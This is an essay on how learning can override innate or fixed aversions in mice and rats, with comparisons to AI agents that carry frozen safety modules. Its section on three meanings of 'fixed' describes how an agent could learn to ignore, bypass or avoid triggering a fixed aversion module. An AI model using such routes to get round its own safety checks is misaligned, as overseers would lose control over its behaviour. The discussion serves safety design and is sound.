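# Fixed aversions under learned control, in brains and in AI agents

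## Hardwired and learned parts of an aversion

A laboratory mouse that has never met a bird of prey will run for shelter when a dark disk expands overhead. *Extinction and subsequent updating of innate fear responses* (2025) showed that the mouse stops running if the disk keeps appearing and no harm follows.

An aversion is a disposition to avoid or withdraw from something, and it can be inborn, learned or built in by an engineer. Some designs for AI agents build in an aversion to dangerous actions and try to shield it from later training by placing it in a fixed module, whose own parameters do not change while the agent learns or works. The mouse was born with its escape response, yet it learned to stop escaping. This raises the question of whether fixing the module protects the aversion or only changes where learning can cancel it.

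*[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, by the physicist turned AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (last revised in January 2026), sorts brain regions by whether they "learn from scratch". As Byrnes defines the term in the preceding post, *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 2. “Learning from scratch” in the brain*, a region learns from scratch if its early outputs help the animal no more often than chance, and become useful only through learning within the animal's lifetime. A neural network with random starting weights fits this definition, as does an empty memory. Byrnes puts more than 90% of the human brain by volume in this class, which he calls the learning subsystem: the cortex, the hippocampus, the cerebellum, the striatum (a deep structure involved in choosing actions) and the amygdala (a structure in the temporal lobe that learns and expresses many threat responses).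 On his account, genes supply these regions' learning rules, large-scale wiring and learning rates, but not the content they learn.

The rest of the brain, mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, is the steering subsystem. Byrnes compares it to what programmers call business logic, the code that handles specific requirements, such as which extra form a Texas tax return needs. The brain's equivalents would be rules like "when cold, get goosebumps", or a set reaction to the sensory signs of a cliff edge. Some of these rules control the body directly, which makes sense where an animal needs the behaviour from birth or where a single mistake is fatal. Others steer what the learning subsystem learns by sending it reward and similar signals, which is how the steering subsystem got its name.

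Byrnes distinguishes the parts of the brain that learn from the parts that are hardwired, and considers both kinds ancient. He finds the same division in fruit flies, where smell signals go both to a region that learns and to another that handles inborn responses. He admits that his view resembles the "triune brain" theory, which Paul MacLean and Carl Sagan popularised in the 1960s and 1970s, but he calls that theory rubbish. It held that the brain evolved in three successive layers: a reptilian core, a limbic system and a neocortex. The earliest vertebrates, half a billion years ago, already had precursors of all three.

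Byrnes's map places the amygdala, often pictured as a primitive fear centre, in the learning subsystem, with part of it grouped with the cortex and part with the striatum. When the prefrontal cortex calms the amygdala, then, one learned part is largely regulating another. This makes the most obvious biological model of a fixed aversion under learned control rather uninformative about whether learning can cancel something hardwired. Suppression of a brainstem reflex is a closer test. *Flexible inhibitory control of visually evoked defensive behavior* (Fratzl, Koltchev and colleagues, 2021) reports that mice no longer escaped from a visual threat when light was used to activate the ventrolateral geniculate nucleus (vLGN), an inhibitory group of cells below the cortex. The activity of the vLGN's connections to the midbrain also varied with the animal's earlier experience of threats, so experience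 changes how strongly this inborn reflex is inhibited.

### Why an inborn reflex needs a crude detector

Byrnes's division rests on an argument about wiring. Suppose mice that run from hawks leave more offspring. For the reaction to be inborn, some cells that respond to hawk-like sights need a connection to the cells that start the animal running. Genes can lay down that connection only if the responding cells sit in a predictable place and do the same job in every mouse. Cells in the visual cortex don't meet this condition, because the cortex learns its patterns from whatever the individual animal happens to see. It may or may not learn a pattern that corresponds to an expanding dark blob, and even if it does, the genome can't specify in advance which neurons will carry that pattern.

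The detector therefore has to be in tissue that does not learn its patterns from scratch. For vision, Byrnes points to the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure. *An ethologically relevant paradigm to assess defensive response* (2024) describes it as the main target of the retina in rodents and the structure that organises their inborn responses to visual threats.

He has a more specific reason for thinking that learned patterns lack addresses. In his post on learning from scratch, he points to granule cells, tiny neurons that several learning regions use to mix incoming signals in many combinations, apparently at random on the local scale. The human cerebellum alone has about 50 billion of them, and a genome of less than a gigabyte could hardly list their connections. Genetically identical fruit flies differ in the corresponding wiring. Neurons that receive these randomly mixed signals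 can use them only by learning how.

One reader of the post objected that the cortex is less random than this. Animals that have never seen anything, because experimenters had closed their eyelids, already have cortical cells tuned to the orientation of edges. The objection is correct if "random at birth" is taken literally. It weakens the argument about reflexes less, because that argument depends only on the cells for complicated patterns being unpredictable, and an edge is a much simpler pattern than a hawk.

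The trigger for the mouse's escape is simple. *Divergent midbrain circuits orchestrate escape and freezing responses to looming stimuli* (2018) tested 58 male mice that had never seen the stimulus. Three expansions of a dark disk within three seconds made them either bolt and then freeze, or freeze at once. Position also matters. In *Visual spatial location influences selection of instinctive behaviours in mouse* (2023), mice escaped in 75% of trials when the disk expanded on an overhead screen and in 53% when it expanded on a screen to the side, where they also took about four times as long to react. The mouse needs no concept of a predator to escape, since a flat shape on a monitor is enough if it grows and is roughly where a bird would be.

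Fear of heights is a second case, and the evidence for it does not depend on Byrnes's theory. Untrained male mice fear heights, and *A non-image-forming visual circuit mediates the innate fear of heights* (2024) traces this fear to a pathway that does not rely on the primary visual cortex. The pathway runs from some cells in the vLGN to the periaqueductal gray, a midbrain region that organises defensive behaviour. This result supports a separate visual system for inborn reactions, but it complicates the anatomy. The vLGN cells in this study drive fear, while stimulating the vLGN in Fratzl's experiments abolished escape, so not all of the nucleus suppresses defensive reactions.

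On this view an animal needs two sensory systems for each sense. Taste signals go to both a cortical area and a nucleus in the brainstem, as visual signals go to both the cortex and the colliculus. The hardwired system gives the right reaction before any experience, while the learned one picks up patterns that no genome could anticipate, such as the smell of one particular tree. Byrnes says he would put both into an artificial mind, and disagrees with David Linden's book *The Accidental Mind*, which treats the duplication as a sign of clumsy evolutionary design.

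The drawback is that the steering subsystem has no direct access to concepts. A brainstem cannot respond to debt, popularity or soy sauce unless some further mechanism links them to signals it can use. Byrnes sees the same difficulty in AI. People would want an advanced system to care about concepts such as acting ethically, but these are somewhere inside a large learned model, unlabelled, and a programmer cannot simply write code that refers to them. A fixed safety module has the same problem. It can look for cues simple enough to specify in advance, but then it will miss dangers that don't resemble those cues. It can instead read the concepts that the agent has learned, but then further learning can alter what it reads. Engineers, unlike evolution, can train a detector on a complicated concept first and then stop its training. This puts the concept into the module but doesn't determine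 what the rest of the agent does with the module's output.

### How well the division holds up

Smell fits worst into Byrnes's division of the brain into learning and steering subsystems. Predator odours repel animals that have never met the predator, so by his reasoning a route should run from the nose to the hypothalamus or brainstem without passing through the cortex or amygdala. In *I'm confused about innate smell neuroanatomy* (2023), he looked for such a route and found only scattered reports. He called the amygdala a "mish-mosh" of unrelated cell groups and gave 60% odds that, on closer study, he would move its medial part into the steering subsystem, though he remained confident about many other parts. His 2026 revision mentions an obscure pathway from the nose that may be the missing route, but still places the amygdala in the learning subsystem.

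Byrnes was already unsure about the medial amygdala, and experiments give him good reason to be. Root and colleagues (2014), in *The participation of cortical amygdala in innate, odour-driven behaviour*, showed that mice need a stereotyped circuit from the olfactory bulb to the cortical amygdala for their unlearned aversion and attraction to odours. Howe, Chan and colleagues, in *Control of innate olfactory valence by segregated cortical amygdala circuits*, stimulated one part of this region, the posterolateral cortical amygdala. Activating its front end made mice avoid a place, while activating its rear end attracted them. The neurons in the front end project mainly to the medial amygdala.

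These results weaken Byrnes's map of learned and hardwired regions more than the reasoning behind it. Howe and colleagues note that fibres from the olfactory bulb reach the posterolateral cortical amygdala in a regular pattern, but reach the neighbouring piriform cortex without one. An unlearned aversion thus seems to run over predictable wiring, as Byrnes's reasoning requires, but through a region he had assigned to learning. So "the amygdala is learned" is too broad, and the correction about prefrontal control is safest for the basolateral and central nuclei, the parts Byrnes says he knows better.

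Counts of cell types give the division broader support. In *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, a preprint from the Broad Institute, Chen and Macosko (2026) draw on recent atlases of cells across the entire mouse brain. The cortex and cerebellum hold the most neurons, but these belong to comparatively few types. The greatest variety is in deep structures such as the hypothalamus and brainstem. They argue that learning tissue grows by copying a general-purpose unit, much as engineers enlarge a neural network by adding parameters, while steering tissue grows by adding new kinds of cell for particular problems. Swallowing, for example, requires a brainstem circuit that activates dozens of muscles in sequence and coordinates them with breathing. Aversions fit the pattern, since stimulating specific cell groups in rodents can bring on thirst, itch, nausea or the urge to breathe.

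Chen and Macosko thank Byrnes for the idea of the two subsystems, so their reading of the atlases does not independently confirm his. A large number of cell types suggests that genes specify a region in detail, but it does not show that the region cannot learn. Byrnes expects that evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker would reject a cortex that learns from scratch, because they hold that it contains inborn modules. Even a sympathetic essay in the magazine Asterisk calls his theory "far from validated in its details". The question about fixed aversions would still apply if the boundary between the subsystems were drawn quite differently, because it requires only that some aversions work before any learning, in circuits that later learning changes little.

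### Three meanings of "fixed"

The steering subsystem changes little, but it is not literally fixed. Byrnes describes a connection in the mouse hypothalamus that strengthens as the animal wins fights, making it more aggressive. He also describes a circuit in rats that raises the appetite for salt after repeated shortages. He thinks of these as counters, a handful of adjustable numbers with a set job, quite unlike the millions of parameters in a trainable network. Chen and Macosko add that puberty, body fat and social dominance shift the strength of inborn drives. In an AI agent, by contrast, an engineer can hold every number in a module constant. The benefit of doing so depends on what one means by "fixed".

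A module can be "fixed" in three senses: its parameters don't change, the same input always produces the same output, or its output always moves the agent's behaviour in the same way. Anyone who wants a safety aversion to last wants its effect on behaviour to be fixed, but freezing a component guarantees only that its parameters are.

A smoke alarm can lose its effect on behaviour without any change to its circuit. Apart from wear, its sensor, threshold and siren are the same after five years. Its response to smoke is nearly fixed too, although some models have a hush button, a second input that silences the siren for some minutes even if the smoke remains. If the alarm hangs in the kitchen of someone who often burns toast, that person learns within a few weeks that the siren means toast, and ignores it. They also tie a plastic bag over the sensor before frying anything.

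Let *x* be what the module senses and *a* = *f*(*x*) its output, where *f* never changes. The agent's behaviour is π(*x*, *g*·*a*), where π is the rest of the agent and *g* is the gate, which sets how strongly the aversion's output counts. Learning can push *g* towards zero, as with the ignored siren. It can also leave *g* alone and change π until *a* makes no difference to what the agent does. And because the agent's actions help determine *x*, it can learn to keep *x* away from the values that trigger the aversion, as with the plastic bag. Each of these is a learned override, a learned change that stops an intact aversion from controlling behaviour.

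Connecting the module straight to the motors, with nothing trainable in between, might close the first two routes, but an outside input could still block the response. The mouse's escape reflex comes close to this design, since Byrnes describes it as a bird-detecting circuit wired directly to a running-away circuit, both in the brainstem. Fratzl and colleagues could still stop the escape through an inhibitory input from outside, whose activity depends on the mouse's experience.

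## How the prefrontal cortex restrains the amygdala

Neuroscientists have studied learned control of an aversion most closely in a case where the aversion is also learned, unlike the mouse's escape from the dark disk. In fear conditioning, a rat hears a tone and then gets an electric shock to its feet. After a few pairings, it freezes (stops moving) as soon as the tone starts. If the experimenter then plays the tone many times without the shock, the rat freezes less and less, a decline called extinction.

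*Neural circuits for the adaptive regulation of fear and extinction memory* (2024), a review of the rodent research, describes the brain pathways involved in conditioning. Signals from the tone travel through the thalamus and cortex to the basolateral amygdala, the amygdala's main entrance for sensory information. Signals about the shock seem to come from the parabrachial nucleus in the brainstem. Both sets of signals converge on the same cells, and the connections there change permanently. This change depends on NMDA receptors, molecules that many forms of learning require. From then on, the tone alone excites basolateral cells enough to drive the central nucleus, the amygdala's output. The central nucleus activates parts of the hypothalamus and brainstem, including the periaqueductal gray, which produces the freezing.

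The reaction is therefore largely hardwired, and conditioning gives it a new trigger. In people, too, the amygdala seems to produce the reaction rather than store the knowledge of danger. *Prefrontal cortex, amygdala, and threat processing* (2021) reports that patients with amygdala damage sweat less than healthy people in response to a signal that has preceded shocks, yet can say afterwards that the signal meant a shock. Patients with a damaged hippocampus and an intact amygdala have trouble saying what the signal meant.

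### Why extinction seems to leave the fear in place

In the 1920s, Ivan Pavlov saw his dogs' extinguished responses to signals for food return by themselves after a while. This gave him reason to doubt that extinction simply reverses conditioning, and he proposed that it was a special form of inhibition. Milad and Quirk (2012), in *Fear Extinction as a Model for Translational Neuroscience*, describe the same kind of relapse in conditioned fear, along with several other kinds that also suggest extinction is not a simple reversal.

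Spontaneous recovery is the return of suppressed fear after time passes, without any further shocks. The rat's brain must therefore have kept the association between tone and shock. The suppression was less durable than that association.

In renewal, the fear returns because the tone sounds outside the place where extinction happened. A rat that learned to fear the tone in box A and lost that fear in box B stays fairly calm when it hears the tone in B, but freezes again in A. It also freezes in a third box where it has never been shocked. The rat seems to fear the tone in general and to treat box B as an exception.

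When a rat receives a shock without the tone after extinction, it fears the tone again. This is called reinstatement. Harm from any source may therefore be enough to lift a suppression, even if the animal learns nothing new about the cue. If an experimenter pairs the tone and shock again, the rat relearns its fear faster than it first learned it.

Most researchers conclude that extinction adds a second memory ("tone, no shock") which competes with the first. The relapses show only that the fear survived in some form, not necessarily at full strength, so the original connections could also weaken somewhat during the new learning. There are exceptions. Milad and Quirk report that in rats too young to be weaned, extinction appears to erase the fear from the amygdala, and doesn't depend on place or need the prefrontal cortex. In adult rats and in people, extinction training shortly after the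 fear memory has been reactivated suppresses the fear in a way that resists relapse.

In the notation of the previous section, ordinary extinction in an adult leaves *f* mostly unchanged and lowers the gate *g*. But *g* varies with the place, the time since training, any recent shocks and stress. If a rat goes through extinction 15 minutes after conditioning, it stops freezing during the session as usual, but the fear is back at a later test. The 2024 review attributes this to the stress of the shocks, which leaves infralimbic cells firing less than normal for about half an hour.

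### The route from the infralimbic cortex

If extinction works by inhibition, some circuit must supply the inhibition. Early searches for that circuit were largely unsuccessful. In 1993 Joseph LeDoux's laboratory found that rats with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), low in the middle of the frontal lobe, acquired fear normally but had trouble losing it over several days. Michael Davis's laboratory could not reproduce the result, perhaps because it measured startle instead of freezing or damaged a slightly different area.

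In 2000, Gregory Quirk and colleagues lesioned the infralimbic cortex in rats, a region usually compared with part of the human vmPFC. The lesioned rats stopped freezing during the extinction session about as well as other rats, but the next day they froze as if the session had never happened. Lebron, Milad and Quirk (2004) found the same pattern and noted two possible explanations. The vmPFC might be the only place that stores the extinction memory, or other structures might store it and the lesioned rats might be unable to retrieve it.

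In the standard account, the infralimbic cortex suppresses fear in two steps. Its outgoing fibres excite their targets, so they can restrain the amygdala only by exciting cells that inhibit others. The most likely candidates are the intercalated cells, clusters of inhibitory neurons within the amygdala that inhibit the output neurons of the central nucleus. In 2003 Quirk and colleagues found that when they stimulated the prefrontal cortex, these output neurons responded less to input from the basolateral amygdala or the cortex. On the standard account, the tone can still call up the fear memory, but the resulting signal doesn't leave the amygdala.

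Later experiments, reviewed by Milad and Quirk, provide evidence that extinction depends on the intercalated cells and that the connections these cells receive from the basolateral amygdala grow stronger during extinction. This strengthening requires infralimbic activity. Part of the learned suppression therefore seems to be located in the amygdala itself.

A rival account puts the inhibition earlier. In *Fear extinction requires infralimbic cortex projections to the basolateral amygdala*, Bloodgood, Sugam and colleagues (2018) point to the infralimbic fibres that run to the basolateral amygdala, where the tone and the shock become associated. If the inhibition acts there, the tone may produce a weaker fear signal, leaving less to block at the central nucleus. Both accounts could be right, because basolateral cells also excite the intercalated cells, so infralimbic fibres could activate the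 intercalated cells through the basolateral amygdala.

Extinction is tied to the place where it was learned, which neither pathway explains. This link depends on the hippocampus, which represents the rat's surroundings. Cells in the ventral hippocampus excite inhibitory neurons in the infralimbic cortex, so they can switch off the region that suppresses the fear. When experimenters activate this connection, rats freeze at an extinguished tone even in the box where they learned it was safe. Silencing it reduces renewal, the return of fear in other boxes.

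The prefrontal cortex may also restrain fear through the nucleus reuniens, a part of the thalamus that links it with the hippocampus. *Thalamic nucleus reuniens coordinates prefrontal-hippocampal synchrony to suppress extinguished fear* (2023) used light to silence this nucleus in rats just before the first tone of a recall test. The 12 conditioned rats with the nucleus silenced recalled extinction less well than 10 conditioned controls, which had the same surgery but with a protein that does not respond to light. The nucleus was also silenced in eight rats that had never had a shock, to check that silencing did not simply make rats anxious. The proposed explanation is that the prefrontal cortex uses this route to keep the hippocampus from retrieving the memory that belongs to the wrong place. The rat would then be calm partly because it does not recall the shock, and not only because its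 reaction is blocked.

### Learning the suppression and recalling it

A lesion made before training is still there at the test, so a rat that freezes on the second day may have failed to store the extinction memory or failed to use it. To address this problem, Milad and Quirk (2002) recorded from single infralimbic cells at each stage. The cells did not respond to the tone during conditioning or extinction, but they did the next day, when the rats had to remember that the tone was harmless. The rats with the strongest responses froze least. Milad and Quirk then imitated these responses with brief electrical pulses during the tone. Rats that received the pulses froze less, and their extinction became stronger. In the neighboring prelimbic cortex, which later work linked to the expression of fear, the cells did not show this pattern and the pulses did not have these effects.

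This looked like a safety signal that controls fear at the moment of recall, but the evidence from the electrical pulses can be explained another way. *Freezing response-independent facilitation of fear extinction memory in the prefrontal cortex* notes that a pulse also excites the ends of fibres from other brain areas. Some of these fibres come from the basolateral amygdala, so the benefit might depend on signals from the amygdala to the infralimbic cortex as well as signals in the other direction.

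The signal is also temporary. *Amount of fear extinction changes its underlying mechanisms* (2017) followed 19 rats through repeated extinction sessions. After the first session, 14 rats remembered the extinction well and five remembered it poorly. Infralimbic cells responded to the tone only in the 14 with good memory, and these responses disappeared after several sessions. Once suppression is well practised, it apparently no longer depends on this signal, which makes it harder to name a single place where the override is stored.

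Optogenetics, a technique that uses light to switch genetically modified neurons on or off within a fraction of a second, allowed researchers to separate learning from recall. Do-Monte, Manzano-Nieves and colleagues, including Quirk, used it in rats in *Revisiting the role of infralimbic cortex in fear extinction with optogenetics* (2015). When they activated infralimbic cells during the tones of an extinction session, the rats froze less, both then and the next day with the light off. Silencing the cells during the session did not change freezing at the time, but the rats recalled extinction poorly a day later. Surprisingly, silencing the cells during the recall test had no effect, whether the test came a day or a week after extinction.

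A second group obtained similar results that year with the fibres from the vmPFC to the amygdala. Silencing them during extinction impaired later recall, but silencing them during recall had no effect. Together, the two experiments suggest that the infralimbic cortex helps to build the extinction memory but is not needed to recall it. The cells that Milad and Quirk recorded in 2002 may therefore signal that the tone is safe without calming the animal.

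*Neural circuits for the adaptive regulation of fear and extinction memory* notes that the recall tests in both experiments had only a few trials, which could have hidden a role in recall. Some fear returns spontaneously between sessions, and if the control animals were already freezing for that reason, an effect of silencing would be hard to see. Other laboratories did find an effect with longer tests. Mice froze more when light silenced their infralimbic cells during the tones of a recall test, and drugs that shut the region down had a similar effect in rats.

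Lesion, drug and optogenetic experiments mostly indicate that infralimbic activity during extinction training matters for whether the suppression of freezing lasts until the next day. The common summary is that the region is needed to learn extinction but not to recall it. "Learn" is too broad, because rats without a working infralimbic cortex can still stop freezing within a session. Whether the region is needed for recall is unsettled, and may depend on the length of the test, the species and how much extinction training the animal has had.

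### What the infralimbic memory contains

If the infralimbic cortex stores a memory, it could be as specific as "this tone no longer brings a shock" or as general as "nothing follows this tone". *Backward conditioning reveals flexibility in infralimbic cortex inhibitory memories* (eLife, 2026) argues for the general version.

The first experiment used 38 rats. All learned to fear a tone, and about half then had an extinction session. After a second round of conditioning, every rat had one short extinction session, during which light activated infralimbic cells in some of them. The light immediately reduced freezing in all the rats that received it. At a later test without light, only those that had also had the earlier extinction session still showed a benefit. The proposed explanation is that stimulation retrieves and strengthens an inhibitory memory, so it can have a lasting effect only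 if that memory already exists.

The next experiment, with 36 rats, replaced the earlier extinction with backward conditioning, in which the tone came five seconds after the shock and so signaled that the shock was over. This experience also allowed infralimbic stimulation to improve later extinction. In a further experiment, backward conditioning with a light did not help with a tone, so the experience had to involve the same cue. Stimulation also improved extinction of fear of the tone in rats that had earlier heard it after food deliveries and had never associated it with the end of a shock.

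If this is correct, an animal can learn part of an override without confronting the aversion. An inhibitory memory formed around food could later suppress fear of the same cue.

The evidence is not yet strong enough to rely on heavily. In the reviews eLife published with the revised paper, one referee wrote that "the behavioral effects remain weak" and asked for better support for the mechanism. A reviewer of the first version objected that the final test mixed the retrieval of extinction with new learning, because each tone without a shock is also another extinction trial. Other results conflict with the claim that stimulation needs an existing inhibitory memory. Do-Monte and colleagues improved recall by stimulating the infralimbic cortex during a first extinction session. In *Pharmacological stimulation of infralimbic cortex after fear conditioning facilitates subsequent fear extinction*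 (2024), rats given a stimulating drug there immediately after conditioning, before any extinction, froze less during extinction and at the later test.

### Evidence from people

Researchers cannot place lesions in a healthy person's brain, so the human evidence began with imaging. Milad and Quirk's review describes two-day experiments modelled on those in rats. In healthy volunteers, activity in the vmPFC fell during conditioning and rose by the end of extinction. The next day, the people whose vmPFC responded most to the extinguished signal had the weakest fear responses. Like Quirk's lesioned rats, patients with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) lost their conditioned responses normally within a session but did not retain the extinction the following day. Their vmPFC was also less active than other people's.

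*Interpersonal violence moderates sustained-transient threat co-activation in the vmPFC and amygdala* reports that meta-analyses consistently link both regions to threat processing. It also cites studies of emotion regulation and extinction in which one region tends to be more active when the other is less so. This pattern would be expected if the vmPFC restrains the amygdala, but also if the amygdala restrains the vmPFC or if a third region drives them in opposite directions. The pattern is not universal, since early imaging studies found more amygdala activity during extinction training.

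Brain damage gives a better test of cause. Motzkin, Philippi and colleagues (2015), in *Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Is Critical for the Regulation of Amygdala Activity*, examined four patients who had lost much of the vmPFC on both sides after surgery for large tumours. The patients and 19 healthy people viewed 32 unpleasant and 32 neutral pictures in a scanner. If the vmPFC normally restrains the amygdala, the patients' amygdalas should have reacted more strongly, and on the right side they did. The unpleasant pictures raised the signal in the right amygdala by an average of 0.18% in the patients and 0.08% in the healthy people. The difference remained when the patients were compared with a subgroup of ten healthy people matched more closely for age and sex.

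There was no significant difference on the left side. All four patients had slightly more damage on the right, which might explain this, but with so few patients it is hard to tell. The other measurements are harder to reconcile with the simple account. Although the patients' amygdala was more active, they rated the pictures no more negatively than the healthy group did. The heart normally slows for a moment at an unpleasant picture, but the patients' hearts slowed by about half a beat per minute, compared with 1.3 beats in the healthy group.

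An earlier study of wounded soldiers is even harder to reconcile with the idea that the vmPFC simply inhibits the amygdala. *Focal brain damage protects against post-traumatic stress disorder in combat veterans* (Koenigs, Huey and colleagues, 2008) assessed 193 American veterans of the Vietnam War whose brains had been pierced by bullets or shrapnel, and 52 who had seen combat without a brain injury. PTSD involves fear that persists after the danger has passed, and the usual explanation was that the vmPFC was too weak to restrain the amygdala. If so, damage to the vmPFC should have made PTSD more common.

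| Veterans | Number | Developed PTSD at some time |
|---|---|---|
| No brain injury | 52 | 48% |
| Damage outside the vmPFC and amygdala | 133 | 40% |
| Damage to the vmPFC | 40 | 18% |
| Damage to the amygdala | 15 | 0% |

The bottom row fits the theory, since damage to the amygdala should leave less fear to restrain. These men had damage on only one side, which makes the complete absence of PTSD more surprising. The row above it shows the opposite of what the theory predicts. The groups with brain injuries did not differ significantly in how much combat they had seen or how long they had served before being wounded, so neither explains the gap.

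### Replies and the trouble with the word "vmPFC"

Michael Koenigs co-wrote both studies, and the later one offers a way to reconcile them. Motzkin and colleagues divide the usual theory into two claims: that losing the vmPFC frees the amygdala from restraint, and that an overactive amygdala then causes anxiety. Their scans support the first claim but cast doubt on the second. The vmPFC also helps to produce the bodily side of emotion through its own connections to the hypothalamus and brainstem. Damage to it could therefore free the amygdala while removing part of the system that produces the bodily response to fear.

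Another reply is that PTSD depends heavily on memories, whereas a rat that hears a tone is reacting to something present. Schneider and Koenigs (2017), in *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, discuss a theory that the vmPFC matters most for emotions triggered by thoughts and memories. Patients with vmPFC damage also have trouble imagining future or fictitious scenes. A veteran who can no longer relive an ambush vividly may be protected from PTSD even if his vmPFC no longer restrains his amygdala.

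This reply is somewhat persuasive, but the veterans' symptoms do not fit it well. Damage to the vmPFC reduced all three groups of symptoms by a similar amount, including constant watchfulness, not just flashbacks. Other anxiety disorders were no more common among veterans with vmPFC damage (15%) than among those with damage elsewhere (22%), and the difference could be due to chance. If the region mainly suppressed fear, damage to it should have raised some of these figures.

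Another possible objection is that head injuries often cause widespread damage beyond the visible wound, as Schneider and Koenigs warn. This applies equally to the men wounded elsewhere in the brain, though, and 40% of them developed PTSD. A later analysis of the same 193 veterans, described in Neuroscience News' *New Brain Stimulation Target Could Treat PTSD*, traced the protective injuries to a circuit connected with the amygdala and the medial prefrontal cortex. This makes it less likely that the original result was an accident of where the damage fell, and suggests that parts of the prefrontal cortex help to keep fear going.

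In rats, the prelimbic cortex promotes freezing, while the neighbouring infralimbic cortex opposes it. Koenigs and colleagues cite animal evidence that vmPFC fibres can excite the basolateral amygdala but inhibit the central nucleus. A human lesion several centimetres across could easily destroy both kinds of connection, and its effect would depend on which kind had mattered more.

Schneider and Koenigs note that "vmPFC" has no agreed borders. Lesion researchers use the term for a large territory that includes part of the underside of the frontal lobe, whereas imaging researchers often mean a smaller area on the lobe's inner surface. The larger territory includes the subgenual cortex, beneath the front bend of the fibres that join the two hemispheres, which does not behave like a brake on negative emotion. Motzkin and colleagues point out that it tends to be overactive in people with depression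 and to become less active when treatment works.

In monkeys, the effect of prefrontal damage on fear can depend on the exact site and extent of the damage. In *Lesions of either anterior orbitofrontal cortex or ventrolateral prefrontal cortex*, marmosets became more fearful of a snake after selective damage to either area, both of which lie close to the vmPFC. In earlier experiments, monkeys that had larger pieces of the lower prefrontal cortex removed by suction were quicker than normal to reach for food beside a snake. The results might be opposite because different areas were damaged, or because suction can also cut fibres passing through the removed tissue.

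The human evidence is thus stronger for the claim that the vmPFC restrains the amygdala than for the claim that losing the vmPFC makes people more afraid. None of it comes from testing extinction in people who lack a vmPFC, which would be the closest match to the rat experiments. Motzkin and colleagues proposed conditioning such patients to fear a signal, extinguishing the fear, and comparing the results with those in rats.

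## How mice learn to stop fleeing an inborn threat

A mouse flees from an expanding dark disk (a looming stimulus) without training, whereas a rat has to learn to fear a tone. Neuroscientists have traced the circuit that produces the mouse's flight and found a place where learning can block it.

Fibres run directly from the retina to the superior colliculus, and from there to the periaqueductal gray, where excitatory cells trigger escape. *Cognitive Control of Escape Behaviour* (2019) describes this circuit as a short pathway between detecting a threat and fleeing from it. Freezing uses a separate route, which *Divergent midbrain circuits orchestrate escape and freezing responses to looming stimuli* traced to a different group of collicular cells. Mice can react within a quarter of a second, and *The neural circuits of innate fear* (2016) argues that such speed leaves time for only limited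 processing in the brain.

A mouse does not flee from every dark shape. In *Threat history controls flexible escape behavior in mice*, Lenzi, Cossell and colleagues (2022) cite evidence that the colliculus responds more strongly to a more threatening disk, and that the mouse runs when input from the colliculus drives cells in the periaqueductal gray past a threshold. A low-contrast disk often does not drive them past it. According to *Overwriting an instinct* (Mederos, Blakely and colleagues, 2025), the pathway works without the forebrain, which includes the cortex, hippocampus and amygdala.

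The vLGN is an inhibitory nucleus that can block the pathway from outside because its cells send many fibres to the colliculus. In experiments by Fratzl and colleagues, activating it stopped mice from escaping, and they did not freeze instead. Silencing the cells in ten mice raised escape from low-contrast disks from 23% to 52%.

The inhibition is also selective. Cells in the colliculus that responded only to sights fired about a third less when the vLGN was active, while cells that responded only to sounds fired no less on average. Activating the vLGN's fibres in the colliculus more than halved escape from a disk of medium contrast, but did not significantly reduce escape from a loud, high-pitched sound.

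### Learning that the disk is harmless

If a mouse can reach a shelter, it often keeps fleeing from high-contrast disks for several sessions. This may be because a mouse that always escapes never finds out what happens if it stays. Lenzi and colleagues therefore blocked the mouse's access to the shelter with an opaque wall. They showed the mouse 24 looming stimuli over about 16 minutes, starting at low contrast and increasing it in steps, and then removed the wall.

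The 59 trained mice failed to escape in 171 of 177 later tests with a high-contrast disk, compared with 7 of 132 tests for untrained mice. The trained mice also didn't freeze or turn towards the shelter.

Having recently fled from the disk seems to get in the way of this learning. Lenzi and colleagues let some mice escape from three disks within 12 minutes before the training began. These mice still fled in 13 of 18 tests afterwards, compared with 1 of 30 for mice without the earlier escapes. They had also seen more disks than the others, so boredom with the disk does not explain the learning well. When the three escapes came a day before training, the mice fled in 4 of 18 tests. Training with high-contrast disks from the start worked well as long as the wall prevented escape, so the sight of a strong threat does not seem to be what interferes.

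The training did not make the mice generally fearless. They fled from a burst of noise in 11 of 12 trials, about as often as untrained mice, and they retreated just as often from a live cricket tethered where the disks had appeared. So they had not simply learned that this end of the box was safe. In rats, by contrast, fear extinction depends heavily on the place.

Even before any training, living conditions affect how often mice show this inborn response. Mice that had lived in a group in a large pen fled from the disk in 58% of trials, compared with 94% for mice that had lived alone in the same pen.

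### When the visual cortex is needed

Mederos and colleagues adapted the wall method to find out which brain areas the learning requires. They focused on the higher visual areas, parts of the visual cortex that combine what the animal sees with information about its surroundings and past experience. These areas send fibres to both the colliculus and the vLGN, so the cortex could in principle suppress the escape through either.

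Silencing the higher visual areas in untrained mice did not affect their escapes. The team then used light to silence different parts of the system, either while the mice learned behind the wall or during the test afterwards. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the silencing had no effect.

| Part silenced | Time of silencing | Silenced mice | Control mice | Behaviour at the test | p |
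|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher visual cortex | During learning | 7 | 6 | Still fled | 0.003 |
| Higher visual cortex | After learning | 8 | 6 | Rarely fled | 0.222 |
| Its fibres in the vLGN | During learning | 11 | 8 | Still fled | 0.003 |
| Its fibres in the colliculus | During learning | 6 | 8 | Rarely fled | 0.856 |
| Fibres from the primary visual cortex in the vLGN | During learning | 7 | 8 | Rarely fled | 0.973 |
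| Inhibitory cells of the vLGN | After learning | 9 | 7 | Fled again | 0.005 |

The higher visual cortex thus has to be active while the mouse learns, and its signals have to reach the vLGN. Learning did not depend on the cortex's direct connection to the colliculus, although that looks like the obvious way to control the reflex. The team also tested a slower procedure, in which the shelter stays open and mice learn to stop fleeing over several days. A drug that shut down the higher visual areas prevented this learning too.

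After training, the mice ignored the disk even with these areas silenced. The two groups compared were small and did not differ significantly, so the experiment could have missed a minor contribution from the cortex. It also did not test cortical areas outside the visual system. But silencing the vLGN at the same stage had a large and immediate effect. The mice fled again while the light was on and stopped fleeing once it was off, so by then they depended on the vLGN to suppress their escape.

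This learning somewhat resembles extinction in rats, where silencing the infralimbic cortex during training impaired extinction more than silencing it at recall. The lasting change is easier to locate in mice.

### The change inside the vLGN

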